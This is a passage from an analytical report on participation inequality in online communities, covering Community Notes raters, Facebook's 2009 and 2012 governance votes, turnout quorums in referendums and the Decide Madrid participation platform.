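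A truncated power law is close to an ordinary one for most contributors but falls more steeply among the most active. In the example above, a cutoff at around 500 edits would make people with 1,000 edits about one six-hundredth as common as people with 100, instead of one hundredth. The truncated version has an extra adjustable number, so it can fit data more easily, but the tests checked whether the data justified adding it.

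Participation in these wikis is still very unequal, but anyone who extrapolates from the activity of ordinary members will overestimate both the number of hyperactive contributors and how much they do. The wiki data can't be used to test whether 90% of users contribute nothing, because Tenorio-Fornés and colleagues counted only registered users who had made an edit.

### When heavy users decide what others see

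Heavy users have more power on Community Notes, X's system for adding corrections and context to misleading posts, than on a forum, where other people can scroll past what they write. This is because members' ratings determine which notes the public sees.

Volunteers need an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and no recent violations of X's rules. They start by rating other members' proposed notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can later write their own. X's algorithm publishes a note under the post if enough raters who have disagreed with each other in the past find it helpful. This should stop one political camp from publishing notes merely by outnumbering the other.

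*Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the complete public record from January 2021 to December 2025, about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people. About 20% of raters gave about 80% of the ratings. The Gini coefficient was 0.78 over the whole period. It rose from 0.69 in 2021 to 0.78 in 2022, when many more people joined, and then stayed at about 0.8, so adding raters didn't make participation more equal.

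The most active raters also differed from the rest in their politics. Nudo and colleagues analyzed 18 million ratings of notes on posts by accounts with a known party leaning. They counted approval of a note that called a Republican's post misleading as a sign that the rater leaned Democratic, and vice versa. Raters as a whole were close to balanced between the parties. The least active tenth fell into two camps, but the gap between the camps was much wider in the most active tenth, which also leaned Republican.

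This supports Nielsen's hunch that heavy contributors differ from the rest, but Nudo and colleagues inferred people's politics from their ratings rather than asking them. So an honest rater who mostly sees false posts from one party will look like a supporter of the other.

Nudo and colleagues used X's published algorithm to test whether the hyperactive minority changes which notes appear. They deleted every rating by the ten most active raters, ran the algorithm on all the notes, and compared the results with a run on the full data. They repeated this for the top 100, and so on up to the top 10,000.

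Without the ten busiest raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 publicly visible notes (3%) no longer qualified, or about 460 for each person removed. Another 7,768 notes lost their "not helpful" status, which hides a note on X unless someone chooses to open it. Of the notes rated not helpful in runs with or without 10,000 of the raters, only 69% got that rating in both. Nudo and colleagues describe 10,000 raters as about 0.007% of the total, but 10,000 out of 1.3 million is nearly 0.8%, which is still a small group to have so much effect.

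So a few people do affect what everyone else sees, but it is less clear whether this is because they are partisan or just because they rate so many notes. Deleting any large batch of ratings would probably leave some notes without enough support, and the study doesn't report the effect of deleting the same number from ordinary members. The simulation also assumes that nobody else would have supplied the missing ratings. The results fit a system that depends on a few very active volunteers at least as well as one controlled by a faction. Either would worry an organizer, but the remedies are different. If the volunteers are overstretched, recruiting more raters makes sense, while capping their activity could make a shortage worse.

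Nudo and colleagues suggest that X could cap each person's activity or give less weight to hyperactive raters. The Max Planck Society's *Online discussions* also proposes caps on comments. It reports that paying people to take part broadened participation but reduced inequality only moderately.

### From posts to ballots

A ballot is the strictest cap, because even the busiest member gets only one vote. If everyone who had ever posted on van Mierlo's forums had voted on a rule, turnout would have been 19% of registered accounts, and the 641 people who wrote 74% of the posts would have cast 5% of the votes. The fact that 1% of users write most of the content therefore does not imply that only 1% will vote, or that the busiest 1% will control the result.

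The share of members who ever post is a better guide to turnout, but still not a good one. Voting takes less effort than writing a message, so some people who never post might vote. But people post on a stop-smoking forum to get help or company, and voting on its moderation policy gives them neither. The 19% also accumulated over years, whereas a ballot might be open for a week. Turnout could therefore be higher or lower than the posting rate.

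None of these studies matched a community's posting records with its list of voters, which would show whether heavy posters are more likely to vote. The closest evidence comes from research on petitions. In work on electronic democracy, Bright and colleagues group the petition site change.org with forums and Wikipedia as sites with very skewed participation. Since a person can sign a given petition only once, the skew on change.org must come from people who sign or start many petitions. This suggests that one-per-person limits don't prevent concentration when there are many things to sign, but it doesn't link posting to voting.

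Posting records are a better guide to comment periods, which usually have no limit per person. An AI company that invites comments on a draft of its model's rules should expect a small group to write a large share of the comments. Counting people instead of comments keeps one person's 200 objections from being counted as 200 people's. But anyone who reads the comments before forming a view will still read mostly that group's opinions. The same applies to the discussion before a vote, so heavy contributors can affect the result by much more than their own votes.

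Activity logs are also useful for studying communities that vote constantly. Suppose a forum with 1,000 members holds 50 votes a year. Twenty members vote every time, and another 200 vote once each, spread evenly over the year. The forum can truthfully report that 22% of its members voted that year, but the average proposal attracts only 24 voters, 20 of whom are the same people every time. Those 20 cast 83% of the year's ballots, so the regulars control the outcomes even though each member gets one vote per proposal. Community Notes is similar, with millions of notes instead of 50 proposals. In blockchain organizations, where votes can be weighted by tokens, even the vote on a single proposal can be just as lopsided.

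If the same forum held two votes a year and each occasional voter still voted once, 120 people would vote on each proposal, and a sixth of them would be regulars.

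## Facebook's three user votes and the effect of turnout thresholds

Facebook let all its users vote on its terms once in 2009 and twice in 2012, the largest test of how users act when they can vote on a platform's rules. The company promised to follow the result if more than 30% of active users voted, but turnout never reached 0.5%. Facebook adopted its own proposal all three times, although nearly nine in ten voters opposed each of the last two, including the final proposal to abolish the votes.

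### The promise of 2009

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms of service, and a consumer blog claimed that the new terms gave the company complete control over users' photos and videos, even after they closed their accounts. ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* (2009) reports that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg defended the change, then backed down when the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, threatened to complain to the Federal Trade Commission.

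Later that month Facebook (2009) published drafts of a set of principles and a "Statement of Rights and Responsibilities" to replace the old terms. The statement condensed almost 40 pages of legal text into fewer than six. Users could comment for 30 days and then vote, and the result would bind the company if more than 30% of active registered users took part. Later policy changes could also go to a vote if enough people commented on them. The process did not cover decisions about products.

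The main academic study of the episode is by Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, in *A Democracy called Facebook?* They describe the procedure for later changes as follows:

1. Facebook posted a draft and invited comments, officially for 30 days, though it sometimes allowed only 7 or 14.
2. If more than 7,000 users commented, the draft went to a vote. Otherwise Facebook adopted it.
3. Users had seven days to vote through an app on the site. They could accept or reject the whole package but not individual sections.
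4. If more than 30% of active users voted, the majority's choice was binding. Otherwise it was advisory. An active user was anyone who had logged on in the previous 30 days.

Only two of the eleven drafts that went through this procedure attracted enough comments for a vote.

As Facebook grew, the number of comments needed to force a vote stayed at 7,000, while the turnout needed to make the result binding rose from 60 million voters to about 300 million. By late 2012, a binding result required more than 40,000 voters for each comment needed to force the vote.

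### The three ballots

In April 2009 users chose between the existing terms and the two new documents. Most reports say voting lasted a week, but ABC News said four days. Facebook said only that more than 600,000 people had voted. Associated Press' *Facebook users' vote ending way short of threshold* (2009) reported about 609,000 votes on the last morning, and Adweek's *Facebook Governance Results* reported about 650,000 on closing day. About 74% of voters backed the new documents, and Facebook adopted them.

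The second vote, in June 2012, was on revisions to the Statement and to the Data Use Policy. EPIC's *Facebook Users Force Vote on Privacy Changes* (2012) counted 10,500 comments in English and another 30,000, generated by the campaign group Europe v. Facebook, on the German version. One change let Facebook keep some advertising data for more than 180 days, according to Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012). Of the 342,632 people who voted, 297,883 wanted to keep the old documents, but Facebook adopted the new ones within hours.

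In December 2012, Facebook users voted on a package of proposed changes that would end voting, let the company combine their data with data from newly acquired Instagram, and change the controls on private messages. Schrage, writing for the company in *Our Site Governance Vote*, reported an audited total of 668,872 votes, of which 589,141 were for keeping the existing documents.

| | April 2009 | June 2012 | December 2012 |
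|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Over 600,000 | 342,632 | 668,872 |
| Users | 200 million | 900 million | 1.01 billion |
| Turnout | 0.3% | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| Votes needed to bind | 60 million | 270 million | 303 million |
| Votes needed ÷ votes cast | 100 | 790 | 450 |
| Share in favor of Facebook's proposal | 74% | 13% | 12% |

The number of voters nearly doubled between June and December 2012, but December turnout, as a share of users, was still less than a quarter of the 2009 figure. About as many people voted in December 2012 as in 2009, although the site had five times as many users. If people vote only for their own benefit, the calculus of voting predicts that the number of voters will level off in this way. But it also predicts only a few thousand voters, and hundreds of thousands of people voted even though the results were almost certain not to be binding. The wish to express anger probably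 explains their participation better. The dip in June 2012 also suggests that a vote's subject and publicity matter a good deal, but three votes are too few to separate these influences from the growth in users.

Some news reports misstated the turnout or the voting rule. Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote* first gave December's turnout as "67 tenths of one percent", a hundred times too high, and later corrected it to 67 thousandths. A FindLaw column said that 30% of users had to approve the new terms, and DW's *Facebook in the firing line* (2012) reported that Facebook had imposed the 30% threshold for the first time that December. A user who relied on the news could easily have misunderstood what a vote would do.

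### Apathy or bad design?

After the last vote, ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012) concluded that many users didn't really care about their right to vote. The evidence for this is decent, because Facebook publicized the votes. In 2009 it translated the documents, put a message on users' home pages and, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Voters Approve New TOS* (2009), showed its own advertisements 60 million times. In December 2012 it emailed over a billion people.

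Facebook emailed users about the December vote. Silicon Republic reported that it hadn't done so in June, although it did advertise that vote and post notices in news feeds. If the emails accounted for all 326,240 additional votes in December, they produced about one vote for every 3,100 users emailed. They probably produced fewer, since some people must have voted because their right to vote was at stake.

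On the other hand, we can't tell whether users cared about the vote if the email went to their spam folder. Engelmann and colleagues analyzed 5,269 comments that users posted around the December vote, and found that lack of notice was one of the main themes. Some users found the email in a folder they never opened, or only discovered it the day after voting closed. One user had spent six days telling friends about the vote and claimed that over 99% of them hadn't known about it. These complaints came from people annoyed enough to write, so we can't use them to estimate how many users missed the notice.

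Engelmann and colleagues also argued that Facebook knew how to raise turnout. In an experiment on 61 million users during the 2010 congressional elections, its messages had a significant effect on turnout, and posts telling people that their friends had voted worked much better than plain information. They wrote that Facebook didn't use such effective methods for its own votes. This isn't quite right for 2009. Adweek reported that a company spokesman listed "stream stories from users who vote" among the publicity for that year's vote. Turnout was highest that year, but the vote also followed a widely publicized dispute.

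The rules themselves made voting harder than it needed to be:

- The threshold counted everyone who had logged on in the past month, but voting lasted only a week. Someone who visited on one random day in 30 had less than a one in four chance of being on the site while voting was open.
- Users had to judge long legal documents. Talking Points Memo referred its readers to a change on page 23.
- Anyone who liked the new message controls but wanted to keep the right to vote had to accept or reject both.

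Users also had good reason to think that their votes wouldn't count. After the 2009 vote, Facebook's general counsel, Ted Ullyot, wrote that "we're going to consider lowering the 30-percent threshold", as quoted in eWeek's *Facebook Releases Results of Governance Vote*. Ortutay (2009), in *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall*, also reported that the company would consider it. Kobie, in *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*, wrote that Facebook "would lower" the threshold, but Ullyot had committed only to considering it. The threshold was still 30% in 2012. Kobie also quoted researchers who had dismissed the 2009 vote as "democracy theatre".

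Still, the prospect of being ignored can't have deterred everyone. Nearly twice as many people voted in December as in June, even though Facebook had overridden 87% of the June voters.

Facebook's 30% threshold was too high for almost any vote that people can ignore. Bad publicity could explain why turnout in the December vote was 0.07% instead of, say, 2%, but it is a poor explanation for missing the threshold. If users who didn't notice the vote would have been as likely to vote as those who did, better publicity alone could have raised turnout to 30% only if no more than one user in 450 had noticed the vote. That is hard to believe after a billion emails. Turnout was also below 30% in the 2023, 2024 and 2025 elections of the Organization for Transformative Works, whose volunteers and supporters are presumably far more committed to their archive than most people are to a social network.

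Facebook reasonably refused to treat the December voters as representative. If users had been evenly divided, opponents would have needed to be about seven times as likely to vote as supporters to produce this result. That could easily happen with turnout this low, since it would mean that 0.12% of opponents and 0.016% of supporters voted. But the company had even less evidence that users wanted the change, since only 79,731 of them had voted for it.

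Facebook gave other reasons for ending the votes. In June, Schrage had announced a review of the process in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote*, arguing that regulators in the United States and Ireland now held the company to account. In November, the company complained that the 7,000-comment rule rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. It kept the comment periods, and Schrage said users' comments had changed the wording on privacy controls and on sharing data with affiliates in the December documents, which the vote did not affect.

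### When a "no" vote helps "yes" win

Many countries also require a minimum turnout for referendums. Italy's constitution requires a majority of eligible voters to take part, according to International IDEA's *Quorum requirements for a referendum to be valid*. Costa Rica requires a turnout of 30% of registered voters for ordinary laws and 40% for constitutional amendments. The closest match to Facebook's rule is in Poland and Portugal, where *Referendums in Europe* reports that a referendum with turnout of 50% or less is only advisory. Governments can still act on the question after a low turnout, as Portugal's parliament did when it legalized abortion in 2007 after a second referendum on it had missed the quorum.

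When a referendum misses its quorum, the existing law normally stays in force, so opponents of a change can win by staying home. For example, a forum of 1,000 members might pass a proposal only if yes votes outnumber no votes and at least 300 members vote. If 200 members support a proposal and 150 oppose it, it passes when they all vote but fails when the opponents stay home, because turnout is then only 200.

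| "No" votes | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | Fails for lack of a quorum |
| 99 | 29.9% | Fails for lack of a quorum |
| 100 | 30% | Passes, 200 to 100 |
| 199 | 39.9% | Passes, 200 to 199 |
| 201 | 40.1% | Fails, 201 to 200 |

When the hundredth opponent votes, the proposal passes comfortably instead of failing. In general, if *Y* people vote "yes" and *Y* is less than the quorum *Q*, opponents should cast either fewer than *Q* − *Y* votes or at least *Y*. Any number in between, as in a partial boycott, lets the proposal pass. Opponents who don't think they can outnumber the supporters should therefore boycott the vote.

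At Facebook, by contrast, low turnout favored the change, because the company had written the proposal and decided what to do if a vote missed the threshold. Supporters of the change who expected to lose were therefore better off not voting. Turnout was so far below 30% that few people can have abstained for this reason. However, Facebook, which benefited from low turnout, was also in charge of publicity. This doesn't prove that it held anything back, but an organizer could avoid the suspicion by keeping the old rules whenever a vote misses its quorum.

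Some measures that failed under a turnout threshold would have passed if more people had voted against them. From 1997, Oregon required 50% turnout for local property tax measures. *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda* (Herrera and Mattozzi, 2010) cites a study of 1,117 of these measures, in which 141 failed because of the quorum. Half of those 141 would have passed if enough additional people had voted to reach the quorum, even if all of them had voted no.

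Herrera and Mattozzi also list national referendums with the same problem. In 1999, 91.5% of voters backed a change to Italy's electoral system, but turnout was 49.6%. The change would have passed if about 0.4% more of the electorate had voted, even if they had all voted against it. In Colombia in 2003, where the quorum was 25%, one of 15 proposals passed with 25.1% turnout and the other 14 failed with about 23.4%, although around 90% of voters supported them. These large majorities suggest that opponents stayed at home deliberately. But Herrera and Mattozzi chose the examples to illustrate their theory, and the same numbers could arise if most people agreed with a proposal and few cared enough to vote.

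### How a quorum can lower turnout

In a model by Herrera and Mattozzi, a quorum lowers turnout, even though its usual purpose is to ensure that enough people take part. Two campaigns, one for a reform and one for the status quo, each decide how much to spend on getting their supporters to vote. Neither knows how much support it has, and every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. A campaign that spends *x* gets a fraction 1 − *e*^(−*x*) of its supporters to vote, so each extra unit of spending brings in fewer people than the one before. In their numerical example, winning is worth 4 units to either side.

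| Quorum | Status quo campaign spends | Reform campaign spends | Expected turnout | Chance that the reform passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or below 16% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 0 | 0.96 | 31% | 59% |
| 40% | 0 | 1.19 | 35% | 43% |
| Above 49% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Without a quorum, each side gets half of its supporters to vote. With a quorum of 40%, the status quo campaign gives up on persuading people to vote and hopes turnout will be too low. The reform campaign has to reach 40% turnout alone. It spends more and gets about 70% of its supporters to vote, so the reform passes only if at least 57% of the electorate supports it.

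Herrera and Mattozzi call this the quorum paradox, because the quorum lowers expected turnout from 50% to below 40%. In their example, an organizer who wants turnout of 40% should set the quorum at only 12%, low enough that the status quo campaign still tries to win the vote when interest is high. For a target of 30%, their formula gives a quorum of about 9%. Even a 9% quorum is more than 130 times the turnout in Facebook's last vote, so turnout there was too low for a strategic boycott to have been the main problem.

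In the row for a 25% quorum, the quorum surprisingly makes the reform more likely to pass. The status quo campaign saves money by boycotting the vote, but its supporters then can't vote down a reform that reaches the quorum. A modest quorum meant to protect existing rules may therefore make them easier to change.

The model assumes that nobody votes unless a campaign mobilizes them and that the two campaigns are equally capable. Most platform votes have no organized campaigns, so the model applies best to disputes where a company, a trade group or a body like Europe v. Facebook can mobilize large numbers of voters.

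Data on real referendums also suggest that turnout quorums raise abstention. In *Referendum Design, Quorum Rules and Turnout*, Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2008) studied all referendums held in current European Union countries between 1970 and 2007, and estimated that quorums raised abstention by more than ten percentage points. This estimate alone is weak evidence that quorums caused the difference, because countries with a quorum may also differ from the others in other ways that affect turnout.

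Experiments deal with that objection. For *What are the best quorum rules?*, Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2019) put 216 students at the University of Heidelberg into groups of nine for 48 rounds of voting. In each round, a computer assigned every student to support either change or the status quo. Students stated the most they would pay to vote, from 0 to 100 points. The computer then drew a random cost for each student, and those whose offer covered it voted. Members of the winning side received 425 points. Anyone who voted also received 25 points, to imitate a sense of duty.

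Because the costs were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a student who offered 67 points had about a 67% chance of voting. When the status quo side was expected to have a slight majority, its members offered 67 points on average without a quorum and 40 when at least four people had to vote. Supporters of change raised their offers from 46 to 57, which was too little to offset that drop.

The quorum also made the minority more likely to win. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues calculated the chance of each result from the students' offers. When three members of a group wanted the status quo and six wanted change, the quorum raised the minority's chance of winning from 11% to 22%. When the status quo side was in the majority, the quorum reduced its chance of winning by five percentage points.

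Boycotts can also undermine the secrecy of the vote, as Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010) pointed out in *How quorum rules distort referendum outcomes*. If all the opponents are expected to stay at home, anyone who votes is presumably a supporter, and the opponents can put pressure on them. This would be a problem on a social network that told people which of their friends had voted. That method raised turnout the most in the 2010 experiment, but it would be risky in a vote with a quorum.

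### Alternatives to a turnout quorum

Under an approval quorum, a proposal passes only if "yes" votes outnumber "no" votes and reach a minimum share of the membership. A "no" vote can never help the proposal pass, so opponents have no strategic reason to abstain. In the Heidelberg experiment, an approval quorum of three changed the students' offers only slightly, and it raised the status quo's chance of winning by four percentage points whichever side had the majority.

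However, Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2015) found in an earlier experiment that an approval quorum also lowered turnout and encouraged boycotts, though less than a turnout quorum did. The students in that experiment got no reward for voting itself. Users of a social network or a chatbot probably feel little duty to vote on its rules, so the earlier result may apply better to platforms.

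Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues also tested a rejection quorum, which blocks a proposal if enough people vote against it, even if more people vote for it. This encouraged opponents to vote and gave them a lot of power. When four members of a group wanted the status quo and five wanted change, the status quo's chance of winning rose from 34% to 52%. Such a rule might suit a change that could seriously harm a minority of users, but would be a bad way to settle routine questions.

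Other organizers require a proposal to gather a minimum number of supporters or signatures before it is considered, as with Madrid's 1% rule and Finland's 50,000 signatures. Opponents can't defeat a petition by abstaining, because it can succeed without their signatures. Herrera and Mattozzi suggested that stricter requirements for calling a referendum might be better than a quorum if the aim is to protect the status quo. But a signature count reflects organization as well as public interest. Many of the comments posted around Facebook's last vote were copies of the same few messages.

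For a forum of 1,000 members, the options might look like this:

| Rule | A proposal passes if | Can an extra "no" vote help it pass? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | "Yes" beats "no" | No | Twenty people can decide for everyone |
| Turnout quorum | "Yes" beats "no" and at least 300 vote | Yes | Opponents can win by staying at home |
| Approval quorum | "Yes" beats "no" with at least 150 "yes" votes | No | A popular change can fail because its supporters don't bother to vote |
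| Rejection quorum | "Yes" beats "no" and fewer than 150 vote no | No | A minority can block what most voters want |
| Signature count | 50 members sign, then "yes" beats "no" | No | An organized group can keep forcing votes |

### The case for having a threshold

Without a turnout threshold, twenty friends could rewrite the rules of the forum above during a quiet week. Advocates of quorums worry about "false majorities", in which a committed minority wins because most of its opponents don't vote. They also argue that a decision made by very few people lacks legitimacy, and that some changes should need broad agreement. These concerns are reasonable, and they are stronger online, where one person can open several accounts.

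But a turnout quorum does little to prevent a minority view from passing as the majority's, since even at 30% turnout all the voters could come from one side. To be sure that most members support a proposal, an organizer would need "yes" votes from more than half of the membership, which almost no platform could get. DAOs have a similar problem, because a few large holders can meet a quorum counted in tokens.

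A threshold can more realistically guard against decisions by very small groups, and a fixed number of votes is enough for that. All three Facebook votes would have counted under a threshold of 300,000 votes, which is more than any group of friends could cast honestly. Under an approval quorum of 250,000 votes, voters would have adopted the new terms in 2009 and kept the old documents in both 2012 votes. The quorum wouldn't have made the voters typical of Facebook's users, and the company would still have had to accept that less than 0.1% of users could decide its rules on data.

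## Turnout and participant skew on government participation platforms

Turnout in online votes run by governments hasn't been high, even though governments have advantages over Facebook. They keep registers of residents, so they know how many people are entitled to take part, and they can promise to spend money on the result. Madrid runs one of the world's best-known participation platforms, but none of its votes or budgets up to 2019 drew more than 8% of eligible residents.

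### How a proposal becomes policy in Madrid

Activists from Spain's anti-austerity protests of 2011 entered Madrid's city government in 2015 and launched Decide Madrid that September. Residents can use it to hold debates, propose policies, comment on the city's plans and decide how to spend part of its budget. The platform won a United Nations award in 2018. Pina, Torres and colleagues report in *Decide Madrid* that around 100 institutions in 33 countries had adopted the platform's free software or were about to.

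In 2021 the city council commissioned an evaluation from the GovLab, a research group that studies public participation. Noveck, Gambrell and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding and Strengthening Engagement on Decide Madrid*, describe the route that a proposal has to take:

1. A registered user writes the proposal. Anyone can register, including people who live elsewhere.
2. Within twelve months, 1% of residents over 16 (28,564 people in 2022) must support it by pressing a button. Only residents with verified accounts can do this.
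3. The public debates the proposal on the site for 45 days.
4. Residents over 16 have seven days to vote for or against it.
5. If a majority is in favor, the council takes 30 days to study whether the proposal is legal, feasible and affordable, and then decides whether to carry it out.

The city's leaders promised to treat a majority vote as binding, but this was only a political promise, because the Spanish constitution doesn't allow binding referendums.

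Users submitted more than 28,000 proposals between 2015 and 2021. Two reached the vote, both from the platform's first year, and about nine in ten voters approved them in February 2017. The city then rejected one, a proposal for a single ticket for all public transport. The other, a 14-point sustainability plan, led to a new climate monitoring commission. Noveck and colleagues count only this proposal as having become policy.

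Most proposals fell far short of the 27,662 supporters they needed. Davies (2020), in *Online platforms of public participation*, reports 23,000 proposals and just over 3 million clicks of support, an average of about 130 per proposal. The city had already halved the requirement from 2% to 1% in 2016. Even a popular proposal for mass tree planting expired with 20,602 supporters.

Noveck and colleagues suggest that duplicate proposals split the available support. In 2021, for example, two users separately proposed stricter fines for people who don't clean up after their dogs, and each got just over 1,000 supporters. Even if nobody had supported both, a merged proposal would have had only about 2,000, or 7% of what it needed. Merging duplicates would tidy the site without getting many more proposals to a vote.

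### Why participation fell, and where it grew

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals per year | 6,190 (2016–2018) | 1,190 (2019–2021) |
| People taking part in the proposals section | Over 5,200 (2016) | Under 600 (2020) |
| Clicks of support for proposals | 1,111,469 (2015) | 32,226 (2020) |
| People taking part in city consultations | Under 400 (2019) | Over 21,000 (2021) |

These figures come from Noveck and colleagues, whose count of people in the proposals section probably covers only those who wrote proposals. Support fell sharply between 2015 and 2020. The 2015 total accumulated in only about four months, and the entire 2020 total would barely have been enough to bring one proposal to a vote.

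Noveck and colleagues blame the high threshold, the lack of results and the lack of feedback from city staff, who aren't allowed to tell proposers that an idea is illegal or already in force. This fits the calculus of voting. A click takes almost no effort, but residents who have watched thousands of proposals expire have good reason to think another click won't matter.

The website Democracy Technologies also points to politics. A conservative government took over in 2019, halved the participatory budget and discarded 182 projects that residents had already approved. The yearly averages for proposals can't separate the two explanations, because they compare the three years before 2019 with the three years starting in 2019.

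Neither explanation accounts for the decline in debates, which never had a threshold. Pina and colleagues report that users started 37.8 debates a day in the last four months of 2015 but only 1.5 a day in 2016 and 0.7 in 2018, all before the change of government. Much of the early activity was probably curiosity about a new site. Interest in debates recovered somewhat in 2020, when the city added discussions for individual neighborhoods.

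Participation held up better in participatory budgeting, in which residents propose projects and vote on which ones to fund. About 45,500 people took part in 2016, 91,000 in 2018 and 75,600 in 2019, though even the 2018 figure was only 3.4% of eligible residents. The city had raised the money available from €60 million to €100 million, and projects didn't need a minimum number of supporters. Some residents resubmitted failed proposals as budget projects to get around the 1% rule. But the city was slow to deliver, and by its own account carried out only around 15% of the winning projects in 2019.

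Participation in consultations, where the city asks for comments on its own plans, rose more than fiftyfold between 2019 and 2021, although the number of consultations hardly changed. Noveck and colleagues argue that people respond when the city has asked a question and seems to want the answer. This is plausible, but 2019 is a poor baseline, since a 2016 consultation on air quality had received over 6,000 comments, and the later figures include a popular consultation about life during the pandemic. Even after the increase, the 21,000 people who took part were less than 1% of residents over 16.

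Turnout in the city's own votes fell sharply after the first voting period, in February 2017, when 214,076 people voted. Pina and colleagues give totals of 92,829, 9,854 and 275 "votes" for the next three periods, but don't make clear whether these are people or answers to individual questions. The drop is large either way, but it is weak evidence that residents had tired of voting, because the last two periods covered only some districts and the final one asked people to choose names for a kindergarten and a cultural center.

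### Why Finland's initiatives do better

Finland has had a similar system since 2012, with almost the same threshold. Parliament must consider any citizens' initiative that collects 50,000 signatures, about 0.9% of the population. The GovLab's *Learning from Decide Madrid* (2022) reports that 56 of more than 1,000 initiatives had reached that number, including one for same-sex marriage, which became law in 2017.

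About 5.6% of Finnish initiatives got a hearing, nearly 800 times the rate for Madrid's proposals (0.007%). The gap is mostly because people in Madrid wrote so many proposals. Finns started about 100 initiatives a year in a country of 5.5 million people, while users of Decide Madrid submitted about 4,500 proposals a year in a city of just over 3 million. If every Madrid resident over 16 had supported exactly one proposal a year, the average proposal would have had about 640 supporters. Finland had about 18 times as many successes per year as Madrid.

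That is still a large difference, and part of it is probably due to salience, meaning how much people notice an issue and care about it. Marriage law affects the whole country, and the national media can tell every potential signer about a campaign in one evening. Many of Madrid's proposals concern litter, graffiti or parking, and a resident who wants more parking on her street gains little from parking on somebody else's. The two proposals that reached a vote concerned the whole city.

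Parliament's duty to respond should also make a signature seem more worthwhile. But Madrid did worse even though its leaders promised to carry out what voters chose, whereas Finland's parliament only has to consider an initiative and can reject it. Finland's promise may be more believable because it is written into law and because dozens of initiatives have reached parliament. Madrid had two early successes, one of which the city then rejected, so people there had much less reason to keep taking part.

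The GovLab's comparison doesn't test any of this. Finland and Madrid differ in issues, media and legal duty at once, so comparing one country with one city can't show which matters most.

A city can also review ideas without setting a threshold. On Better Reykjavik, a platform that a non-profit built for Iceland's capital, users rate each other's ideas and the city reviews the five most popular every month, however few people vote. Noveck and colleagues credit this commitment with attracting 20–25% of the population to the site. That figure presumably counts anyone who has been active there, because turnout in the city's annual vote on neighborhood projects is much lower. *Online tools for public engagement* (Bojic, Marra and Naydenova, 2016) reports that it fell from 8.1% in 2012 to 7.3% in 2015.

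Estonia instead set a national threshold of only 1,000 signatures, less than 0.1% of the population. Within two years, more than 50 proposals had reached either that threshold or the 1% required in cities. A low threshold means more proposals for officials to read, but it also gives residents more evidence that their proposals are being read.

### Who takes part

Noveck and colleagues had data on 668,244 registered users of Decide Madrid. Fewer than 6% of those who gave their age were under 30. People aged 65 or over made up 23% of Madrid's population, but 17% of users and 12% of those who submitted proposals.

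More women than men had registered, yet men were the majority of participants in every section of the site. The evaluation's text gives a split of 57% men to 42% women for proposals, but the underlying counts show that split for consultations. In debates, 1,300 men and 580 women took part. Noveck and colleagues suggest that harassment might put women off, but they question how relevant this is on a site where most people don't use their real names.

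These figures are less reliable than they look, because users supplied the information themselves and about a third left out their age or sex. In the debates, another 750 participants didn't state their sex. If all of them were women, women would have outnumbered men by 1,330 to 1,300. That is very unlikely, but the true imbalance could still be much smaller than two to one. Missing answers hardly affect the 57% to 42% split, where only 1% of participants didn't answer.

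The age figures may also exaggerate the shortage of young people. If the site calculates age from a date of birth, someone who registered at 25 in 2015 would no longer count as under 30 in 2021, even if they never logged in again. The city supplied no data on income or education, so the evaluation can't show whether richer or better-educated residents took part more.

Other platforms have a similar or larger gender imbalance. Noveck and colleagues report that men made up nearly 75% of users on Mudamos, a Brazilian site where citizens propose and sign bills. The figure was 74% for Rahvakogu, which in 2013 collected ideas for reforming Estonian democracy.

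The city of Reykjavik commissioned an online survey of 2,500 residents. Bojic and colleagues report that 43% of those with a university education had heard of Better Reykjavik, compared with 16% of those who had completed only primary school. Lack of internet access is a poor explanation for the gap, since almost 98% of Icelanders had internet at home. Even if everyone who knew about the site had been equally likely to use it, university-educated residents would have been 2.7 times as likely to take part as those with only primary schooling.

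About two thirds of residents surveyed said they had heard of Better Reykjavik or its sister site for neighborhood budgets, which is hard to reconcile with the 43% and 16% figures unless the sister site was much better known. Still, the direction of the skew matches an evaluation cited by Davies, which found that participation on Better Reykjavik leaned towards people with degrees, people with higher salaries and people aged 36 to 55.

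Publicity can reduce this kind of skew only if people stay away because they don't know about the site. Davies reports that 56% of Madrid residents knew about the city's platform but less than 10% had registered, so most of those who knew about it hadn't signed up. The city spent €200,000 promoting the platform in 2016, but the resulting burst of activity didn't last.

Some cities have tried to reach young people by letting them decide how to spend public money. Helsinki lets residents aged 12 to 17 propose and choose projects worth €150,000 a year, using a site built on the Decidim platform. A separate budget gives teenagers a decision of their own, but it doesn't bring more of them into votes that are open to everyone.

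### Compared with postal votes, elections and meetings

Organizers can judge online skew better by comparing it with the skew of the method they would otherwise use. Madrid's February 2017 vote allows one such comparison, because residents could vote online, by post or at ballot boxes in the street. The city sent a ballot to every resident over 16. According to Iglesias Alonso and Barbeito Iglesias (2020), in *Participatory Democracy in Local Government*, the vote cost about €1.1 million, or roughly €5 per voter.

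Of the 214,076 voters, 54% voted by post, 35% on the website and 11% at ballot boxes. Online voters made up 2.8% of eligible residents, while voters by all methods made up about 8%. The shares below are calculated from Iglesias Alonso and Barbeito Iglesias's breakdowns for each method.

| Share of voters who were | Online | By post | At ballot boxes | All methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–29 | 21% | 15% | 12% | 17% |
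| Aged 65 or over | 5% | 23% | 24% | 16% |
| Women | 46% | 53% | 54% | 51% |

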